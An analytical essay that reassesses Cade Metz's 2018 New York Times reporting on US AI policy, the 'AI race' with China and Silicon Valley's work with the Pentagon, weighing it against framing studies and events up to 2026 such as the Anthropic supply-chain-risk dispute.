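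Metz wrote accurately that the budget "aims to" cut research, and he could not have known the result. But he could have told readers that Congress decides the budget and was already leaning against the cuts. Thomas Kalil, who complained about the administration's direction, fairly described what it wanted but not what American science would end up getting.

However, the increase does not show that Washington had made AI a priority. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university computing research, received only 3.9 percent more, by its own account. Holt's list of the law's emerging priorities included supercomputers, fusion and weather research, but not AI. A general rise in science funding was also not the central strategy that Jack Clark had said was missing.

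### Was the White House silent?

Taken literally, the headline was wrong. The administration had addressed AI in policy documents, and OSTP (2019) later collected the relevant passages in a set of slides. In August 2017, the administration named machine learning and autonomous systems in its guidance to agencies on research priorities for the 2019 budget. In the National Security Strategy that December, it promised to "prioritize emerging technologies critical to economic growth and security", listing AI last, after technologies that included encryption and data science. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, it committed to "invest broadly" in military uses of AI, including the "rapid application of commercial breakthroughs". This is roughly the ambition Metz wrote about in March.

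The timing was awkward as well. On 12 February, the day of Metz's story, the White House published its budget request for 2019. In its May fact sheet it described this as the first in history to designate AI as a research priority. (The same request would have reduced the National Science Foundation's research spending by 3 percent.)

Michael Kratsios's defence that AI had been a priority since "Day 1" is too generous, since the earliest of these documents came out almost seven months after Trump took office. None of them was a plan, because they set no deadlines for progress in AI and no budget for it. China's plan had dates and targets, and the Obama administration had at least published seven research strategies devoted to AI. The body of Metz's story, in which experts say that the White House had "done little to follow through", is more accurate than its headline.

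The vacancy at the top of OSTP was also real. At the CNAS briefing, Congressional Quarterly reporter Gopal Ratnam pointed out that the White House had gone more than a year without nominating a science adviser. "I believe this is an issue," Robert Work answered, though he hoped the administration would turn to innovation in its second year. Trump nominated the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier at the end of July, and the Senate confirmed him in January 2019.

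Meanwhile, the administration had begun to speak publicly about AI. On 10 May 2018 it brought company executives and academics to the White House for a summit, where it announced its new Select Committee. The fact sheet from that month mostly lists measures already under way: looser guidance for self-driving cars, permission for local drone trials, apprenticeships, and the approval of a device that uses AI to detect an eye disease. The approach was for government to remove obstacles and leave the work to companies. This was a policy, but it set no measurable targets for 2030.

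Congress went further and created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence bill that Trump signed on 13 August. Two weeks later, when Metz reported that Mattis had asked for a presidential commission, the congressional one already existed. Eric Schmidt became chair of the congressional commission and Work its vice-chair. Both men had appeared in Metz's March story, and they were soon officially advising the government on the problem it described.

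Trump signed an executive order on AI on 11 February 2019, a day short of a year after Metz's first story. He told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets but provided no new money. In June his administration reissued the Obama research plan with an eighth strategy added, which was close to the remedy implied in that first story. The government also began to count its AI spending more carefully, producing more precise figures than Metz had in 2018. Colvin and colleagues cite official figures showing that the 2020 budget request for civilian AI research included $654 million for projects mainly about AI and another $319 million within other fields.

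### Was the United States falling behind?

According to the March story, Work believed that the United States risked falling behind. At the briefing, held after the Times first published the story, he said the task force would not proceed as though "we're in an A.I. arms race with China", but that China was "without question" the "pacing competitor", the Pentagon's term for the rival against which the military measures its own progress. Work was thinking partly of the economy, which he said had to come before military strength. But he blurred the distinction between competition and an arms race by comparing AI to the space race and warning that China was trying to cancel out America's military advantages and would succeed unless the country responded "more aggressively".

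Earlier in the briefing, Aaron Mehta of Defense News asked whether the panel agreed with Steven Walker, the head of Darpa, who had said a couple of weeks before that China was catching up but the United States was still ahead. Work replied that he would never approach any competition by saying "we're ahead". He would rather assume the two countries were level and "fight and scrape", and he did not think it was helpful to say who was in front. Paul Scharre, who ran the task force, agreed with Work.

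This may be sensible advice for a defence planner, but it is useless as evidence of which country is ahead, because someone who makes it a rule never to claim a lead will sound equally worried whether his country is five years ahead or five years behind. The same applies to his warning in Metz's story.

Husain thought the position would last about five years on current trends, apparently meaning that China would then have caught up. Among those trends he listed visa problems for foreign students and the $150 billion a year that China was supposedly spending, so his forecast was based partly on the misread target. Work said that Schmidt had gone to watch DeepMind's program play Go believing that America was five years ahead, and had come back thinking it would be lucky to be one year ahead. Neither Husain nor Work explained how anyone had measured the lead.

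Walker's opinion deserves more weight than most of these, because an agency that depends on research funding stands to gain from alarm. But he was also vouching for his own agency's work, and his view appears in the transcript only in Mehta's paraphrase.

The Chinese plan is more useful because it is specific. The State Council conceded that there was "still a gap" with developed countries, and that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips. It also claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in AI papers and patents. The government had a reason to dwell on weaknesses, since it was asking for more effort, but specialists could check these claims. Metz, drawing on the Obama reports, wrote that by 2013 China was already publishing more papers on deep learning than the United States. That does not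 contradict the plan's second-place ranking, since deep learning is only one branch of AI.

Metz wrote in February that America's long lead had "started to dwindle". That claim fits this evidence well and is close to what Walker said. It is also better supported than the warning from Work that Metz quoted a month later.

The briefing also complicates the March story's account of what was holding the Pentagon back. Metz had focused on whether engineers would be willing to help. Husain, the one AI contractor on the panel, acknowledged that "not everybody wants to work with the DOD", but most of his complaints were about bureaucracy. He said security clearances took too long and the military bought algorithms through procedures designed for hardware. He had told a NATO official that a buying cycle of five to seven years made no sense in a field that changed every couple of months. He advised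 making things easier for the companies that were already willing. These companies, he said, often built what the Pentagon had asked for and then could not find anyone there to talk to.

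## Whether "race" was the right description: research, critics and later events

In February and March 2018 Metz avoided the word "race" but used comparisons that implied one. Several groups of researchers have since counted how often other journalists described AI the same way.

### How common the race frame was

Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues at CSET made the first of these counts, *Mainframes*, in 2020. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI, published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, Defense One or Foreign Affairs, for any description of AI development as a race between governments or companies. Phrases such as "arms race", "battle for talent" and "Sputnik moment" all counted. They also noted whether each writer was using the idea to explain events, to press for a change or to criticise the idea itself.

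The number of such articles grew after 2012, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, three years before Metz's stories. Most writers used the frame to explain, while the Americans who most often used it to press for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Robert Work, who made the Sputnik comparison in Metz's March story, fits that description.

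The follow-up study, *Contending Frames* (2021), included The New York Times, which the earlier sample had left out. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from American sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 1,702, or 1.4 percent, used the competition frame. The share again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out, and was 1.3 percent in 2020. It was probably close to that around 2018.

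These percentages are almost certainly too low for ordinary journalism. Three distributors of press releases supplied 43 percent of the AI articles. The search was also strict, because a term such as "Sputnik" or "arms race" had to appear within twenty characters of a mention of AI. When the researchers checked 250 articles, they found six that the search should have caught. At that rate, the search would have missed almost 3,000 articles across the whole collection, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found for all four frames.

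The Times used the competition frame 105 times. It published about 3 percent of the AI articles in the collection, so the frame appeared in roughly 3 percent of its AI coverage, about twice the average. But it used the "killer robots" frame even more often, 121 times, which was more than any other outlet. Metz's combination of rivalry with China and unease about weapons was fairly typical of his newspaper.

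In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) studied 3,098 articles published in the Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between 2010 and May 2021. They identified Metz as one of the most prolific writers on AI, with close to 200 articles. Their software sorted the 3,098 articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, and only 112, under 4 percent, fell into the group about China and international competition. That group's typical words include "Chinese", "government" and "trade" but not "race", so an article's inclusion doesn't show whether its author thought there was a race.

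None of this settles whether Metz's stories were fair. Four articles are about 2 percent of his output in that period, and counting words doesn't show whether a reporter believes there is a race or is quoting a general who does.

Newer studies suggest that the Times and its rivals later became more nationalistic about Chinese technology, though not necessarily about AI. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) examined 2,106 reports on China's digital technology in the Times and The Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2023 and found growing "techno-nationalism". *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared 12,924 news stories from four regions and found that North American outlets stressed caution more than innovation or collaboration. That partly reflects a general preference for bad news.

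A smaller study, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), is more relevant to Metz's choice of sources. It examined 208 articles from three American dailies and found a more positive tone when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. It studied hype rather than rivalry, but the result is a reason to care that both people quoted in the March 2018 story belonged to CNAS.

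### Could the description make itself true?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm whether or not anyone was racing. Governments that think they are in a race may neglect safety and cooperation, and may provoke the competition they fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this to the present, arguing that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative becomes widely accepted.

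David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, gave a possible example in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (June 2026). He asked whether American restrictions and statements had strengthened the people in Beijing who wanted China to make all its own chips, but admitted that "we may never know".

Metz's February story contains an earlier, milder example. American officials had published a strategy, Chinese officials had apparently responded with a larger one, and Metz's sources were now using the Chinese strategy to argue for a new American one. Metz reported each step but did not point out that they formed a loop.

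One defense of the "race" label is that China had declared its aim in the 2017 plan, which a reporter covering AI could hardly ignore. CNAS (2019) assessed that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, considered a leading position in AI critical to military and economic competition. It also found that American commentary on China's AI efforts differed greatly from the facts. Even Edelman, who rejects the race label as a "quick quip", said the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China" and that Americans more often used it to justify policies they already wanted.

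But a country can want to lead in AI without pursuing the same goal as its rivals. Kyle Chan, the other guest on the podcast, said that American laboratories were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a human can, while China's government mainly wanted to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, notes that China's "AI+" initiative does not mention AGI.

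This is a strong objection to much of what people in Washington said in the 2020s. It has less force against Metz, whose stories covered research budgets, recruitment and military projects. In its 2017 plan, China did set out to lead in those broader terms.

A better criticism of Metz is that he presented the competition as having two sides. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published about two weeks after his last story, predicted "many AI arms races" among many countries and blamed the mainstream media for suggesting a face-off between the United States and China. Two of Metz's February sources also publicly rejected the arms-race label, Kania in an April 2018 article headed "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race" and Tim Hwang in "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race", which he co-wrote the following year. Metz quoted Kania again in August, so he had access to a source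 who doubted the label. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) counted at least five separate races with China, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security.

### Safety, and who gains from the alarm

CSET's researchers warned in 2020 that governments that believed they were in an arms race might neglect safety and misread each other's intentions. Edelman described a scenario in which an aircraft goes down or an air-defence system fires by mistake, AI is involved, and neither government can explain to the other what happened. He wanted the United States and China to discuss such cases in advance, as Washington and Moscow did about nuclear weapons.

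Metz reported worries about safety and about the difficulty of limiting military use. But the remedies in his stories were all American: a strategy, more research money, a task force, better relations with engineers. Nobody he quoted proposed talking to China. The criticism fits him best here, because a reader who accepted his account would not have known that negotiation was an option.

Transformer's main argument is about money and regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI,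 which sell AI to the military, later warned about China while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. Opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Officials have used competition with China to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to stay ahead of China. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued for selling American technology as widely as possible, also to beat China. Michael Kratsios, who said in February 2018 that he was not worried about foreign competition, later worked for Scale AI and then returned to a senior post under Trump. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance".

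Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and has close links with Anthropic, an AI company that favours export controls. The article names both CSET and Anthropic among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy, so its author at least did not spare organisations connected to the funder.

Only some of this applies to Metz. He reported officials' alarm, which does not mean he shared it, and Thomas Kalil and Jack Clark wanted the government to do more about AI, not to leave companies alone. He also disclosed Work's connection with Maven. But he took for granted that the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's help, and companies would later ask for contracts on that premise.

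### Did Silicon Valley help?

In August 2018 Metz's headline asked whether Silicon Valley would help the Pentagon. Eight years later, most of the large companies are helping.

After the Maven protest, Google promised in its AI principles not to build weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had once ruled out military uses of DeepMind's technology, co-wrote the post explaining the change, and the post cited a global competition for leadership in AI. In April 2026 Google signed an agreement covering classified military work despite objections from more than 600 employees, about a fifth of the number who had signed the Maven letter.

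Other companies made similar choices. *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Barnes, 2026) reported on 1 May that several of the industry's biggest firms had agreed to let the Pentagon put their technology to "any lawful use".

Anthropic had refused that standard. It was already supplying the military with a version of its Claude models, but in February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles. He then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using a company's technology in government work. The government normally reserves that label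 for firms with ties to China's government, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic sued in March to overturn the designation, as Associated Press' *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo supply chain risk designation* (2026) reported.

OpenAI negotiated its own agreement within a day. The Decoder reported that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said the deal excluded mass surveillance and direct control of autonomous weapons. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said none of the leading companies had a coherent policy on military use and that they kept their terms vague on purpose.

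People on both sides of the Anthropic dispute appealed to competition with China. Hegseth wanted unrestricted access so that the military could adopt AI faster than its adversaries, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz warned that losing access to the best American models could undermine the military's advantage. If competition with China can be used to argue both for and against the ban, it does not help much in deciding whether the ban is right.

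The dispute also shows that a company may want to do military work but set conditions on it, a possibility Metz's headline left out. Google's employees wanted their company to stay out of military work in 2018, while Anthropic wanted to do it in 2026 under conditions that the Pentagon objected to. Metz had come closer to this issue in March 2018, when he wrote that it was unclear where Google would draw the line.

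Maven has changed in the direction the protesters feared, and by August 2026 it was suggesting targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. This supports Meredith Whittaker's warning, in the 2018 debate at Google, about how hard such limits would be to set. It does not prove that Google misdescribed its own contribution, which ended in 2019.

Later events have weakened the American half of Metz's contrast between reluctant American engineers and cooperative Chinese ones, and evidence on the Chinese half is still patchy. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February, and cites an analysis linking the AI company DeepSeek to Chinese military healthcare. But the list records the American government's judgement, and work on healthcare is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek's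 engineers would help with weapons.

### Did China catch up?

American experts told the Times in August 2026 that China's AI models were perhaps six months or less behind American ones. Duncan, in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, described a wave of Chinese releases that was narrowing the gap. But Edelman told Brookings in June that the American lead might be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asked.

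Amir Husain forecast in 2018 that America's lead would last about five years, which meant China would catch up in 2023. His forecast was too early, but Metz's more cautious statement that the lead had "started to dwindle" has held up well.

China is much further behind in computing power. Foreign Affairs reported in January 2026 that American companies controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies around 10 percent. The State Council listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017, and they still are. Chan said American export controls were slowing Chinese laboratories now but also pushing China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it competes with the companies those controls would hold back.

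A lead in the best models may also matter less than it seems. *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* (Tan and Li) found that Chinese AI leaders increasingly saw themselves as running a different race from the Americans. Edelman said that some American companies were uncomfortable with Chinese models but used them anyway because they cost about 5 percent as much. Chan expected China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles, where it has the suppliers and factories.

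Military AI is harder to compare, because neither country publishes what its systems can do. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* summarised Times reporting that the Pentagon concluded in 2026 that it was behind China on autonomous drones, after China showed some at a military parade. Drones shown in a parade may not work well in combat, and a defence department that wants money has reasons to think it is behind.

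The United States has more experience of using AI in war. Horowitz told Axios that US operations in Venezuela and Iran had added to an already large advantage over China in operational experience. Researchers studying China have had to rely mostly on documents. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) cites a study of thousands of requests that the Chinese military issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wanted to buy, but they are weaker evidence of what it received or can use. On this evidence there is no single military lead to measure, because China may be ahead in some kinds of drones while the United States has used AI far more in war.

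### The Times returns to the subject

On 16 August 2026 the Times published a long story on the Pentagon, AI and China, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. The story's dateline was Washington, and most of its sources were current or former officials, many of them anonymous.

The main complaint resembled one in Metz's first story, in 2018, when experts told him that the White House had no AI strategy. In 2026 the reporters found plenty of activity but described decisions driven by "whim and influence". In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, and within a month it told them to wait. The National Security Agency, meanwhile, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in American and foreign networks. The administration had barred foreigners from Mythos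 in June and lifted the ban two weeks later.

The reporters used stronger language than Metz had in February and March 2018, writing in their own voice of a "digital arms race", a phrase he avoided in those months. But they were more careful with historical comparisons. When the director of the CIA compared AI to nuclear weapons, they explained where the comparison fails. Only governments controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI and sell it to almost anyone. Metz had included comparisons to the moon landing and Sputnik without examining them in this way.

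They also reported, as the 2018 stories had not, that some Chinese officials had privately begun to discuss a form of arms control for AI. Trump said he would raise the subject with Xi in September. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, thought China was more interested in talks on AI than on nuclear weapons or missile defence. Like Metz, the reporters did not quote a Chinese official saying so.

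They also noted that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for slower development, and that people inside the administration had responded by asking, "What about China?" In 2018, eight years before this Times report, Metz had cited China to explain why the Pentagon wanted engineers' help.
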